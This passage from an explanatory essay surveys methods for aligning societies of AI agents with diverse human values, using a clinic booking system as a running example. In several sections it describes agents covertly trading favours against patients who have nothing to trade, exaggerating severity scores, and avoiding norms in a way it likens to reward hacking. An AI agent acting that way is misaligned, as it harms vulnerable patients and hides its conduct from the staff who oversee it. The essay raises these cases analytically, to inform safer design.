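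The argument relies on research about cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how members of a group see and solve problems. In simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page, randomly chosen groups of competent problem solvers did better than groups of the best individual solvers. This held only under certain conditions, such as the problem being hard and somebody always being able to improve on a solution that wasn't the best. The evidence from real teams is mixed. Gudmunsen cites a review of 80 studies that found negative effects, and suggests that conflict within diverse groups may cancel out the benefits. Artificial systems could add unusual diversity because they lack biological drives, and could combine different senses and a much larger memory in one decision process.

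The simulations are a weak guide to moral questions. Judging whether something is an "improvement" requires a measure of success, and communities A and B disagree about the measure. A strange perspective might reveal an assumption that both communities share, such as that slots must go to individuals rather than families, but the communities would still have to decide whether the assumption was a mistake.

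Gudmunsen also wants a different kind of agent from the clinic's. Systems that learn from human text or feedback plausibly take their moral views from people, so those views are not very independent. Gudmunsen instead proposes evolving artificial organisms in simulated worlds, with as little designer intervention as possible. Organisms with roughly the moral capacities of chimpanzees might emerge first, because cooperation helps organisms survive in most complex environments. Designers could then try to extract these capacities and connect them to a language model. Gudmunsen calls this a speculative sketch.

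Street's dilemma applies here too. Selection in a simulated world would favour organisms that survive there, whether or not their values are true. Gudmunsen could answer that a conclusion shared by two differently biased observers still deserves more confidence than a conclusion reached by only one. But if evolution leads both humans and artificial organisms towards cooperation for the same reasons, their agreement may only show that they faced similar pressures. Cooperation inside a group can also harm outsiders. The booking agents cooperate well when they trade favours, but this harms patients whose agents have nothing to trade.

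Gudmunsen's argument is a better reason to listen to artificial agents than to obey them, because a member can add useful diversity to a group even if it makes worse decisions than everyone else.

### Can agents share human morality?

Deference would matter less if the agents and people shared the same moral concerns. *Moral machines* (2020) takes this approach, arguing that human-level AI can be reliably safe and beneficial only if it has something like virtue or moral character, and that this is a better long-term goal than value alignment.

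Railton thinks that agents could learn moral sensitivity much as they learn language. In an interview with Katrien Devolder about his 2022 lectures on ethics and AI, he points out that programs based on experts' rules for translation or the board game Go stopped improving well below human level, while systems that learned from examples or from playing against themselves did much better. He also doubts that agents need consciousness to be sensitive to moral considerations. In his sense, an agent can show concern for others by giving some weight to their goals. For example, automatic fishing boats that each maximized their own catch would deplete the fish, while boats that also gave weight to the others' catches could learn to fish sustainably.

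The comparison with Go is limited because every Go game has a winner, which gives the program a clear signal to learn from. Nobody can give a booking agent an equally clear signal that it has treated a patient justly, so it would have to learn from human approval or from a stand-in for justice that its designers chose. Railton also notes that agents learn from how people treat them. If drivers trick self-driving cars to merge ahead of them, the cars will learn to block drivers.

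Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine with a huge database of past human decisions. In each new situation, it finds a case that is the same in every relevant way and does what the person did in that case. Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds to moral reasons about as well as people do, but is not responsible for its actions because it always defers to human decisions.

Many philosophers think that moral deference is a problem even between people. In an example from Alison Hills, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so. Gudmunsen describes three explanations of what is wrong with this, and they have different consequences for the clinic:

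| What is wrong with moral deference | Consequence for the booking agents |
|---|---|
| Eleanor doesn't understand the reasons, so she might not see that they also apply to chicken. | An agent told to let pregnant patients skip the queue may not know what to do about a woman who gave birth yesterday. |
| It is hard to identify someone with better moral judgment. | The agents need some way to decide whose judgment to follow. |
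| Eleanor's belief doesn't express her own character, so she is less autonomous. | The agents may not be responsible for what they do. |

The clinic may accept agents that aren't responsible, provided the manager and the designers are. The agents' lack of understanding is more serious, because every clinic eventually faces cases that nobody gave instructions for. The Moral Decision Machine avoids this problem only because its database already contains a matching case. If its database had come from southern hospitals in 1950, it would have reproduced segregation.

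*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses three main doubts about whether building genuine moral agents can work. The first is that moral agency may require something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to build. The second is that people may not want to create such beings only to use them as tools. The third is that autonomous moral agents might not end up with our values. Railton and Gudmunsen reject the claim about consciousness. The doubt about values is harder to answer, because an agent that can really choose its own values can choose ones that people oppose.

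### When misalignment is acceptable

Designers can also give agents a set of human values without trying to make them moral agents. van Lier and colleagues list four obstacles: nobody has undisputed authority to choose the values, a short list leaves too much undecided while a long one contains conflicts, values change, and engineers may be unable to teach a machine all the exceptions. They conclude that full alignment is impossible and that designers should ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable.

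Suppose booking system X makes 20 decisions in every 1,000 that patients and staff would consider wrong, all of them about routine check-ups. Booking system Y makes only five, but each delays a patient with chest pain. Y agrees with people more often, but X is probably more acceptable because its disagreements with them are about less serious matters.

In the framework that van Lier and colleagues propose, the remaining risk has to meet three conditions:

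- It is limited. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, and also on how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small risks add up.
- It is justified. This depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress.
- Its assessment can change when new problems appear.

The condition about justification draws on the distinction between acceptance and acceptability. A technology's risks can be ethically unacceptable even if a majority accepts it and affected groups put up with it because they lack information or alternatives. Trading favours does badly by this standard even if most patients like it, since the chronically ill bear most of the burden. Hidden trades would also fail the condition about reassessment, because the staff can't reconsider a risk they don't know about.

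To apply these conditions, designers would first test what a system can do and ask experts and other stakeholders where it is suitable. They would then introduce it gradually in an organization, where several people can supervise it, and allow private use only within limits learned there. Van Lier and colleagues compare this to living with animals, which people can often do safely without expecting the animals to share human morality.

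Under the framework, people still have to judge which risks are acceptable, and their judgments can be unjust. A panel of white hospital managers in 1950 might have approved a segregated booking system. Including the patients who bear the risk on the panel would make that less likely, especially if they could block a decision, not just comment on it.

van Lier and colleagues developed the framework for robots that keep learning, and leave open how it would apply to systems based on language models. For an agent society, the tests would also have to cover the agents as a group, since tests of single agents can miss practices such as trading favours.

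## Deriving the society's norms from human values

A designer who has decided whose views should count still has to turn those views into a rule the booking agents can follow. Most patients have values in mind, such as relieving suffering and treating people equally, rather than a complete rule, and they rank these values differently. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems have developed methods for inferring each person's values, combining them across people, scoring candidate norms, and training agents to comply.

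### Inferring each person's values

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the first part of this work, inferring people's values, into three steps. Identification finds the values that matter in a particular context, estimation works out how each person ranks them, and aggregation combines the rankings. The data are people's choices and what they say about them.

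Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, describe how this worked in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that consulted its residents on energy policy in 2020. Each resident divided 100 points among six policies and explained the choice in writing. The survey's designers read the explanations and identified five values, including cost-effectiveness, self-determination and the protection of nature. Siebert and colleagues then estimated each resident's ranking:

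1. Start with a table of which values are relevant to which policies.
2. Correct the table for each resident. If someone supports a policy for the sake of cooperation, for example, link cooperation to that policy.
3. Score each value by adding up the points the resident gave to the policies linked to it.
4. Break ties in favour of a value that the resident mentioned.

Suppose a patient at the clinic gives 50 points to "sickest first", 30 to a strict queue and 20 to a lottery. The first rule is linked to the value of need and the other two to equal treatment, so both values score 50. If she also writes that nobody should sit in pain, this breaks the tie and need ranks first.

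A value's score depends partly on which options the survey includes, because a value linked to many options can receive points from all of them. In the Dutch study, the initial table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so this value started with all 100 of each resident's points, and only the later corrections could lower its score.

Choices without explanations are harder to interpret. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour can't reveal what someone wants without assumptions about how they make mistakes. A patient who always accepts late appointments may like them, or may not know she can ask for earlier ones. Written reasons help distinguish these cases, though people can misdescribe their reasons. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) uses text annotated for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic to predict what people mean by a value.

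People may also have no settled ranking of values to find. One of the propositions accompanying Liscio's *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* is that people construct their value preferences when they make a decision. If so, a patient's survey answers in January are weak evidence of what she would think fair in the waiting room in June.

### Combining values across people

Suppose the clinic has estimates for three patients. They give need weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the rest of each patient's weight goes to order of arrival. The agents need one weight for the group. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed choosing it by ℓp-regression, which looks for the value x that minimizes the total distance

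```
( Σ  w_i · |x_i − x|^p )^(1/p)
```

Here x_i is person i's weight, w_i is how much influence that person has, and p determines how heavily large disagreements count. If everyone has equal influence, the result for a single number is easy to calculate:

- p = 1 gives the median, 0.8;
- p = 2 gives the mean, 0.6;
- as p approaches infinity, the result approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme people, 0.5.

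Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimizes the total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimizes the disagreement of whoever is furthest from the result. They apply the method twice, first to what people think each value implies for each option and then to how people rank the values.

They tested it on 795 of the Dutch residents. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place. With p between 2 and 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second, and with p = ∞ all five values tied. A policymaker would learn almost nothing from the group's table linking values to policies when p was 1 or ∞. With p = 1, the table linked no value to any policy, because no link had the support of more than half the residents. The most popular link, between leadership and a policy in which the municipality takes charge, had 45%. With p = ∞, every entry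 in the table was 0.5, because at least one resident had made each link and at least one had not.

The second test used survey data from 34 European countries on two values, religiosity and permissiveness. When each country's influence depended on its population, the choice of p reversed the ranking:

| p | Group's weight on religiosity | Value that ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | permissiveness |
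| 2 | 0.495 | permissiveness |
| 3 | 0.521 | religiosity |
| ∞ | 0.580 | religiosity |

The last figure is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. Population does not affect it, because the influence weights drop out of the formula when p = ∞. The egalitarian result can therefore depend entirely on two of the 34 countries.

The country weights are rough. Lera-Leri and colleagues used the share of people who said religion was important in their lives as the weight on religiosity and counted everyone else towards permissiveness, so an atheist who disapproves of divorce would count as permissive. They present the case as a simplified illustration, and it shows how much the choice of p can matter.

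Whether a given p produces a result closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian extreme also depends on the data. Lera-Leri and colleagues calculated that the result becomes closer to the egalitarian extreme than to the utilitarian one near p = 3 for the Dutch residents, but between 2 and 3 for the countries. They therefore advise policymakers to plot the results for their own data before choosing p.

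Averaging what people mean by a value raises a further problem. In *Finding our common moral values* (2025), Abia, Serramia and Alonso imagine two people who both put security first, but one believes it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. A combined value system will also put security first, but its interpretation of security may suit neither. Abia and colleagues recommend combining personal interpretations only when they differ slightly. They also criticize Lera-Leri and colleagues for not studying their method's formal properties, although earlier research had examined some properties of the distance function it uses.

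Any method also depends on who supplies the data. Abia and colleagues note that 137,622 people, about 6.5% of the city's population, took part in Paris's participatory budget in 2023. If the clinic surveys only patients who use its app, it may miss the values of the oldest and sickest, even if it combines the values it collects perfectly.

### Several agreements instead of one

A group weight of 0.6 describes none of the three patients. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets people form several groups, each with its own value system. Everyone starts with their own weights and a limit on how different another person's may be. People within each other's limits form links. Each person's weights then repeatedly move a little towards those of the people they are linked to, while being pulled back towards where they started. Links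 break when two people's weights are too far apart. Those who remain connected end up with the same weights.

With a limit of 0.2, the patients at 0.9 and 0.8 would form one group, and the patient at 0.1 would be alone. The formula that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use penalizes moving away from a weight more heavily the closer that weight is to 1, so the pair would settle at about 0.88 rather than at the midpoint of 0.85. This gives strong convictions more influence, but it also rewards people who exaggerate them.

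They tested the method on 876 of the Dutch residents and on 36 countries. They set everyone's limit from the distances between participants, using the quartiles of those distances:

| Limit | Groups of residents | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| first quartile | 45 | 11 |
| median | 8 | 2 |
| third quartile | 3 | 1 |

Group members were closer to their group's value system than to the single value system produced by ℓp-regression, particularly with the tighter limits. Part of this improvement is automatic, because smaller groups of similar people need to compromise less. At the tightest limit, many of the 45 groups had only one member.

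The eight groups of residents also ranked the policies very differently. One group's favourite, becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole country, was another group's last choice. The municipality might be able to use different policies in different areas, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, but the clinic can't give one Thursday slot to two patients. If the groups must share a calendar, someone still has to combine their value systems.

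### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory, which studies how groups can reach decisions from individual preferences, sets limits on any such method. The best known is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose at least two people each rank at least three options, and a rule turns their rankings into a single ranking for the group. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

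- it works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete and consistent group ranking;
- if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group;
- the group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's ranking always decides the result.

Many voting rules break the third condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose three patients rank the possible booking rules as sickest-first, queue, lottery, and two rank them as queue, lottery, sickest-first. If the clinic chooses the rule with the lowest average position, the queue wins with 1.6 against 1.8 for sickest-first. If it drops the lottery from the list, sickest-first wins with 1.4 against 1.6, although nobody has changed their mind about either rule. ℓp-regression with p = 2 averages positions in the same way when its inputs are rankings,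 so it can have the same problem.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, because a majority vote meets the conditions if ties count as indifference. It also may not apply when people's preferences have a suitable structure. For example, if every patient wants the group weight to be as close as possible to their own, a majority will prefer the median to any other weight.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use more information than rankings contain. Abia and colleagues mention the economist Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which allows for strength of preference and comparisons between people. Combining the weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 uses this kind of information. But the clinic then has to assume that one patient's 0.9 means the same as another's, and a survey can't easily establish that.

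People can also misreport their weights. With the midpoint rule, the first patient can raise the group's weight from 0.5 to 0.55 by claiming 1.0 instead of 0.9. The median would stay at 0.8 for any number she gave above 0.8. The egalitarian rule protects the person with the most unusual view, but it also gives people with extreme views the most to gain from exaggerating.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory when they train AI systems on human judgments. The theory can help them decide who should give feedback, what form it should take and how to combine it. This work is still useful despite Arrow's theorem, but developers have to choose which of the theorem's conditions to give up, and they can explain that choice to the people it affects.

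### Scoring candidate norms

Combined weights are not yet a norm. To get from one to the other, Carles Sierra and colleagues defined a numerical measure of how well a norm serves a value, in *Value Alignment: A Formal Approach*. They model the world as a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. Each value assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every such step, depending on how much better or worse the new state is by that value. The norm restricts which steps the agents can take. Its alignment with the value is then

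```
sum of these numbers over all steps on all paths the norm allows
----------------------------------------------------------------
                 total number of steps on those paths
```

If there are too many paths to list, a program can simulate a sample of them.

A simplified version for the clinic simulates 1,000 bookings under each rule and counts how many satisfy each value. A strict queue gives every slot to whoever asked first. If that person is also the sickest in 300 cases, the queue scores 1.0 for order and 0.3 for need. If the severity scores are wrong one time in ten, sickest-first gives 900 slots to the sickest patient. If 300 of the 1,000 slots also go to whoever asked first, that rule scores 0.9 for need and 0.3 for order.

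Multiplying these figures by the group's weights gives each rule a total:

| How the clinic combines the patients' weights | Weight on need | Sickest-first | Strict queue | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| median (p = 1) | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.44 | sickest-first |
| mean (p = 2) | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.58 | sickest-first |
| midpoint of the extremes (p = ∞) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | strict queue |

The patients and candidate rules are the same in every row, so the norm depends on the combining rule. The norm switches from the queue to sickest-first when the weight on need reaches about 0.54. The first patient could therefore cause that switch under the midpoint rule by exaggerating their weight to 1.0.

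The egalitarian method also does little for the patient who is worst off. Scored by each patient's own weights, sickest-first gives the patients 0.84, 0.78 and 0.36, while the queue gives them 0.37, 0.44 and 0.93. Choosing the queue raises the lowest score from 0.36 to 0.37 but lowers the average from 0.66 to 0.58. The method is egalitarian about the distance between people's weights, not about what happens to them. Abia and colleagues suggest that a method could instead minimize the distance between the decisions that follow from the group's value system and those that follow from each person's.

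Finding better candidate norms can matter more than finding a better way to combine weights. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022), Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra describe a method for finding them. They write norms with adjustable parameters, simulate a society under many settings, and search for the setting with the highest alignment. Their example is a society whose norms govern how the authorities collect and redistribute taxes. They also calculate how much each norm contributes to the result, and how well norms chosen for one value serve another.

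The clinic's rule could have a parameter too. Suppose it puts the sickest first but lets nobody be overtaken more than three times, and in simulations this satisfies need at 0.75 and order at 0.6. The new rule wins with both the mean (0.69) and the midpoint (about 0.68), though sickest-first still wins with the median. The three patients would give the new rule about 0.74, 0.72 and 0.62. The lowest score is far higher than under either original rule, and the average is also higher.

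An analyst can also score a norm that emerged from the agents' interactions. Suppose the agents traded favours for the slot, and it went to the sickest patient in 30% of bookings and to the first in line in another 30%. This norm would score 0.3 whatever weights the clinic used, which is lower than the score of either rule in the table.

A simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions about how agents respond. If it assumes they are obedient, it will miss the favours they might trade to get round the new rule. It also needs numbers for the values, which people can dispute. Suppose a doctor argues that the queue's score for need should be 0.5 instead of the simulation's 0.3, because people who ask first have often been ill the longest. With need weighted at 0.6, the queue would then beat sickest-first by 0.70 to 0.66.

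### Can a right be a weight?

Adding up weighted scores assumes that enough of one value can always make up for less of another. Many people accept this for waiting times but not for rights. Suppose the clinic gives a weight of 0.9 to not discriminating by race and 0.1 to filling appointments. Rule X never discriminates and scores 0.5 for filling appointments, while rule Y discriminates occasionally and fills every slot:

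```
Rule X:  0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.950
Rule Y:  0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.955
```

Rule Y wins even though nondiscrimination has nine times the weight. Raising that weight to 0.99 would fix this case, but a rule that discriminates slightly less could still win.

A designer who thinks people have a right not to suffer discrimination should therefore remove rule Y from the list before scoring anything. This step is easy to add to any of these methods. But two rights can conflict, and removing every rule that infringes either of them may then leave no rules to choose from. Someone also has to decide which interests are rights, which can't be worked out from the combined weights.

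Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their framework also adds up weighted values, and they describe it as a form of welfarist utilitarianism in which values are different sources of good. A designer can reasonably use that framework for trade-offs between comfort and speed but refuse to use it for trade-offs that involve discrimination.

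### Making compliance worthwhile

Once the clinic has a norm, its agents still have to follow it. An agent that learns by reinforcement will repay a favour instead of helping the sickest patient if that earns it more reward. *Instilling Moral Value Alignment by Means of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, proposes changing the rewards. The method, called ethical embedding, starts with a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The process is multi-objective because the agent receives one reward for its own task and another for ethical conduct. The ethical reward penalizes breaches of norms and favours praiseworthy acts.

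The designer combines them into a single reward:

```
total reward = individual reward + w × ethical reward
```

An algorithm then finds a w just large enough that every policy (a complete plan of what to do in each state) with the highest total reward is also as ethical as possible. Among the equally ethical policies, the agent can choose the one that best serves its own task.

Suppose, as before, that repaying a favour is worth 10 points to a booking agent and helping the sickest patient is worth 4. If the ethical reward is 1 for helping the sickest patient and 0 otherwise, the weight w has to exceed 6. But if the agent would also lose a partner whose future trades are worth 5 points by refusing to repay, w has to exceed 11. The algorithm includes these later losses in its calculation, whereas a manager guessing at a reward might overlook them.

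Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the idea in a game in which agents cross a small grid and find rubbish in the way. An agent can throw it at another agent or carry it to a bin. With the reward the researchers calculated, the learning agent carried the rubbish to the bin and still reached its destination.

The guarantee assumes that the model of the environment is correct, the agent learns the best policy, and the ethical reward measures what it should. If an agent can raise its patient's severity score by exaggerating a symptom, it can collect the ethical reward while someone sicker waits. The guarantee also covers only a single learner. In a society, the other agents are learning too, so the value of a favour can change after the designer has calculated w.

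Agents can also avoid a norm without breaking it. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn its reward. If the clinic's queue has an exception for urgent cases, an agent could delay booking a patient with a minor infection until the infection became urgent, and then ask for the next slot. A check for false reports wouldn't catch this, because the case would really be urgent.

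### Learning the values and the conduct together

Each step so far has used the result of the one before, so an error in estimating the patients' values would affect every later step. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that designers can misspecify values when they describe them by hand, and discusses learning them from demonstrations instead. But demonstrations mostly show good conduct, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that an agent could learn from them to recognize the best conduct and still be unable to tell a poor choice from a terrible one.

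They use comparisons instead. Each person sees pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and says which is better by each value and which is better overall. From these answers, an algorithm learns:

- a reward function for each value, which everyone shares;
- a small number of groups, each with its own weights on the values;
- a policy for each group that acts on its weights.

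To learn from the answers, the algorithm uses a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If two trajectories have total rewards R1 and R2, the probability that someone prefers the first is

```
e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2)
```

For example, if R1 is 2 and R2 is 1, the probability is about 73%. The algorithm adjusts the reward functions and weights until these probabilities fit the answers, and continues to generate questions about new trajectories as the policies improve.

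For booking agents, a trajectory might be a week of appointments. Patients would compare two weeks and say which served need better, which respected order better and which they preferred overall. Comparing weeks is easier than giving need a weight of 0.8, but it requires many more answers. In the test, each simulated person made 100 initial comparisons based on overall preference and 100 for each value.

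The test used two small artificial worlds. In the first, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In the second, a car balances reaching its destination, protecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the algorithm found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
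| Overall preferences that the groups' weights reproduced | about 97% | about 91% |
| The same, for an earlier algorithm | about 92% | about 89% |

The algorithm could describe 14 value systems fairly accurately with only four to six groups. It learned some values less well than others. In the car world, it reproduced about 75% of the comparisons about comfort and about 88% of those about safety.

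Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated people, whose preferences they built as weighted sums of shared values. The results therefore show that the algorithm can recover such preferences, but not that real patients have them. Someone who would reject discrimination whatever the benefit doesn't fit the model. The algorithm also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, so it would have trouble with Abia and colleagues' two supporters of security.

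Alcaraz connects the steps differently, in a pipeline from stakeholders' norms to a trained agent. Advisers that represent the stakeholders exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a reinforcement-learning agent learns from their verdict. A separate algorithm extracts the advisers' arguments from data, so designers don't have to write them all by hand. Keeping the norms explicit lets people inspect why an adviser objected, which they can't easily do with a learned reward function. Alcaraz tested each component and trained the agents in simplified taxi worlds.

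### Have any of these methods worked on language-model agents?

None of the tests described here used a society of language-model agents. ℓp-regression and its decentralized alternative combined survey data, Montes and Sierra used a simulated society, and the learning methods used small artificial worlds. The firefighters' world, for example, has 400 possible states and five actions. An algorithm that calculates a sufficient ethical reward for every state can't be applied directly to a booking agent that writes messages, because the agent can choose among more sentences than anyone could list.

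Some of the components are already common in work on language models. Developers often train these models on people's comparisons between answers, and many use the same Bradley–Terry formula. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite research that personalizes language models with learned user profiles, and other research that groups people by preference and trains one model for all the groups. These methods mostly shape how a single model answers people, and they don't test which norms a population of such models will follow when its members trade with one another.

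Zeng and colleagues found few studies of value alignment within multi-agent systems built on language models. Their survey covers the values of humanity, nations, industries and organizations, but not those of individuals, which are the starting point for value inference.

The clinic could still use the early steps today. It could survey its patients, combine their weights, compare candidate rules in a simulation and give the winning rule to its booking agents as a written instruction. It would lose the guarantee that ethical embedding offers, because an instruction doesn't change what an agent gains by repaying a favour. To check whether the agents followed the rule, the clinic would have to watch them trade with one another and confirm that patients who can't return favours get their appointments on time.

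## Settling disagreements between human groups by argument and institutions

If the clinic adopts sickest-first because it scores highest, members of community A could agree that the arithmetic is correct and still question the clinic's right to average their idea of fairness with someone else's. Another approach is to look for a way of settling disputes that both communities accept, and use it where they disagree.

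Costa assigns the task of settling such disagreements to the moral design of an agent society, which he treats as part of designing its norms, its organization and the limits on who receives which information. He doesn't specify a mechanism, so a booking agent would still have no rule to follow when community A blames it and community B praises it for the same booking.

Other researchers have proposed mechanisms that could fill this gap. We can compare them by asking whose views each mechanism takes in, who wrote it, and what a group can do if it rejects the result.

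### Norms as arguments

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed an advisor that simulates a debate among the people and organizations an AI system affects. They named it after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Since lawmakers and manufacturers can't attend every decision, a program called an avatar represents each of them. The avatar produces arguments by applying its stakeholder's prewritten norms to the facts of a case.

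The rule for which arguments to accept comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. An argument is accepted if every argument that defeats it is rejected, so an argument that nothing defeats is always accepted. An argument is rejected if an accepted argument defeats it. When two arguments defeat only each other, either can be accepted as long as the other is rejected.

Suppose again that a patient with a rash asked for a slot first and a patient with pneumonia asked two days later. Community A's avatar argues for the patient with the rash (Queue), and community B's argues for the patient with pneumonia (Need). Each argument defeats the other, so there are two consistent outcomes and the debate doesn't settle who gets the slot.

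Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, try three remedies in order:

1. Put everyone's arguments together, in case a third party's argument defeats one side.
2. Pool the norms themselves, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
3. Apply rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in which circumstances.

Pooling can produce conclusions that no stakeholder could reach alone. Suppose community A lets emergencies skip the queue but has no definition of an emergency. The medical staff count pneumonia as an emergency but have no rule about queues. Together, their norms support a third argument:

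```
Queue:      The patient with the rash asked first,
            so the agent must give that patient the slot.
Need:       The patient with pneumonia is the most ill,
            so the agent must give that patient the slot.
Exception:  Pneumonia counts as an emergency (medical staff).
            Emergencies may skip the queue (community A).
            So the agent may give the slot to the patient
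            with pneumonia.
```

Permissions outrank obligations in this system because they express exceptions to general rules. Exception therefore defeats Queue, and Queue can't defeat it in return. With Queue defeated, nothing defeats Need, so the patient with pneumonia gets the slot. Community A loses the slot through an exception it wrote itself, which may make the result easier to accept.

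If the other patient had only a moderate fever, the staff might not call it an emergency. Queue and Need would then be deadlocked, and the advisor would need a precedence rule, such as letting the staff's view prevail when waiting could do lasting harm. The communities might also disagree about whether such harm is possible, and Liao and colleagues let the advisor debate that too.

The 2018 version broke deadlocks with a ranking of values instead. In its example, a house with cameras detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The family's norms require the house to tell the parents and not involve the police. The manufacturer's norms protect the customer's privacy unless the law demands a report, while the legal norms require the house to call the police. The teenager could argue that medical use isn't illegal, but an observation that the use was recreational defeats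 that argument.

Two sets of arguments survive, one for calling the police and one against. Liao and colleagues assume a ranking with legality at the top and health at the bottom, and use it to compare the values behind each set in two ways. The first in effect compares the highest-ranked value in each set, so the set with legality wins and the house calls the police. The second compares the lowest-ranked value, which is health in both sets, so the result is a tie. The decision therefore depends on a ranking and a method of comparison that the family may not have chosen. Liao and colleagues suggest that certification authorities could supply the ranking, or users for less critical systems, but they list where it should come from as an open problem.

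By 2023 they had given up a fixed ranking because stakeholders may not agree on one. People still have to write the precedence rules and decide which conclusions conflict, and the choice of conflicts can settle part of a dispute before it begins. In the 2023 example, a smart speaker picks up signs of a grave danger to the public. The user's norms require the speaker both to protect privacy and to report such dangers. In the table of conflicts that all the stakeholders share, protecting privacy counts against reporting, but not the reverse. The user's argument for reporting therefore fails unless another stakeholder's argument defeats the one for privacy.

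The advisor also depends on stakeholders foreseeing what might go wrong. It treats a situation as morally sensitive only if somebody's norm applies to it, and otherwise the agent follows its default program. Suppose both communities wrote norms about free slots. When two agents swap their patients' appointments directly, no slot becomes free, so no norm applies and the advisor does not intervene. The communities could add a norm about swaps once they found out about them. The order in which people write their norms also matters, because a stakeholder who has read everyone else's can tailor its own to win.

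The advisor's main advantage over a combined weight is that it can give the losing side a reason. It can tell the patient with the rash which argument defeated hers and which premises it used, so that she can dispute them. Alcaraz also notes that arguments may be easier for people to follow than other explanations, because they suggest what caused a decision. But the patient can't use the debate to reject a precedence rule that her community never accepted.

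### Rules that the agents negotiate

People write all the norms in the Jiminy advisor. Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019), propose that agents work out their own. They argue that a designer can't foresee every interaction in a multi-agent system, and that people have never agreed on a single set of ethics to build in. They draw on Hume's account of how moral ideas arise from living with other people, and on the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that rational agents would agree to restrain themselves.

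The agents would play a tournament of different games. It might have 100 rounds of a game that rewards players for making the less common choice, then 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both end up worse off if they betray each other than if they cooperate. The agents could simulate the consequences of their actions and recognize one another from game to game. They could also propose rules of behaviour for others to accept or refuse. Selection would favour agents whose rules serve them well across all the games, and the rules that most agents still follow at the end would be the society's ethics.

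Nallur and Collier present this as work in progress and report no results. They warn that the agents might agree on a stable code that is "not palatable to human beings", and suggest programming the system so that it can't generate forbidden rules. But somebody has to list the forbidden rules, and communities A and B would disagree about the list. The proposal also assumes that an agent keeps to a code once it has agreed to it, which would be false if agents at the clinic secretly continued trading favours.

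Patients take part only through their agents, and the result depends partly on each agent's bargaining strength. A chronically ill patient's agent has few slots to offer, so the other agents can ignore its proposals. The agents might well settle on something like the existing trade in favours. A tournament would still be a useful test before the clinic opened the system to patients. Staff could see which rules the agents tend to adopt and show those rules to the people they would affect.

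### Making the whole system answerable

Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh argue in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* that it isn't productive to ask how one agent should act in a dilemma. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Both stealing and letting the family starve are wrong, so Chopra and Singh fault the society that left him no better choice. An agent with one appointment slot for two very ill patients may be in the same position, and the remedy may be to hire another doctor.

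They define a system as ethical, by a given set of values at a given time, if its outcomes fit those values at that time. A system can therefore fail the test even if everyone in it follows the rules. Their example is a lender whose algorithm doesn't use race but rejects creditworthy Black applicants. A regulator doesn't blame the lender, because it broke no rule and wasn't negligent. The lender still has to account for the outcome, and the regulator can close the loophole and require quarterly monitoring. The clinic could treat the trade in favours similarly. If chronically ill patients wait longest, the manager has a reason to change the rules even if no agent broke them.

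Chopra and Singh divide this governance into three activities. In design, stakeholders choose norms meant to serve their values and ask whether they have left anyone out. In enactment, they check whether people and agents behaved as expected. In adaptation, they use what they learned to revise the norms.

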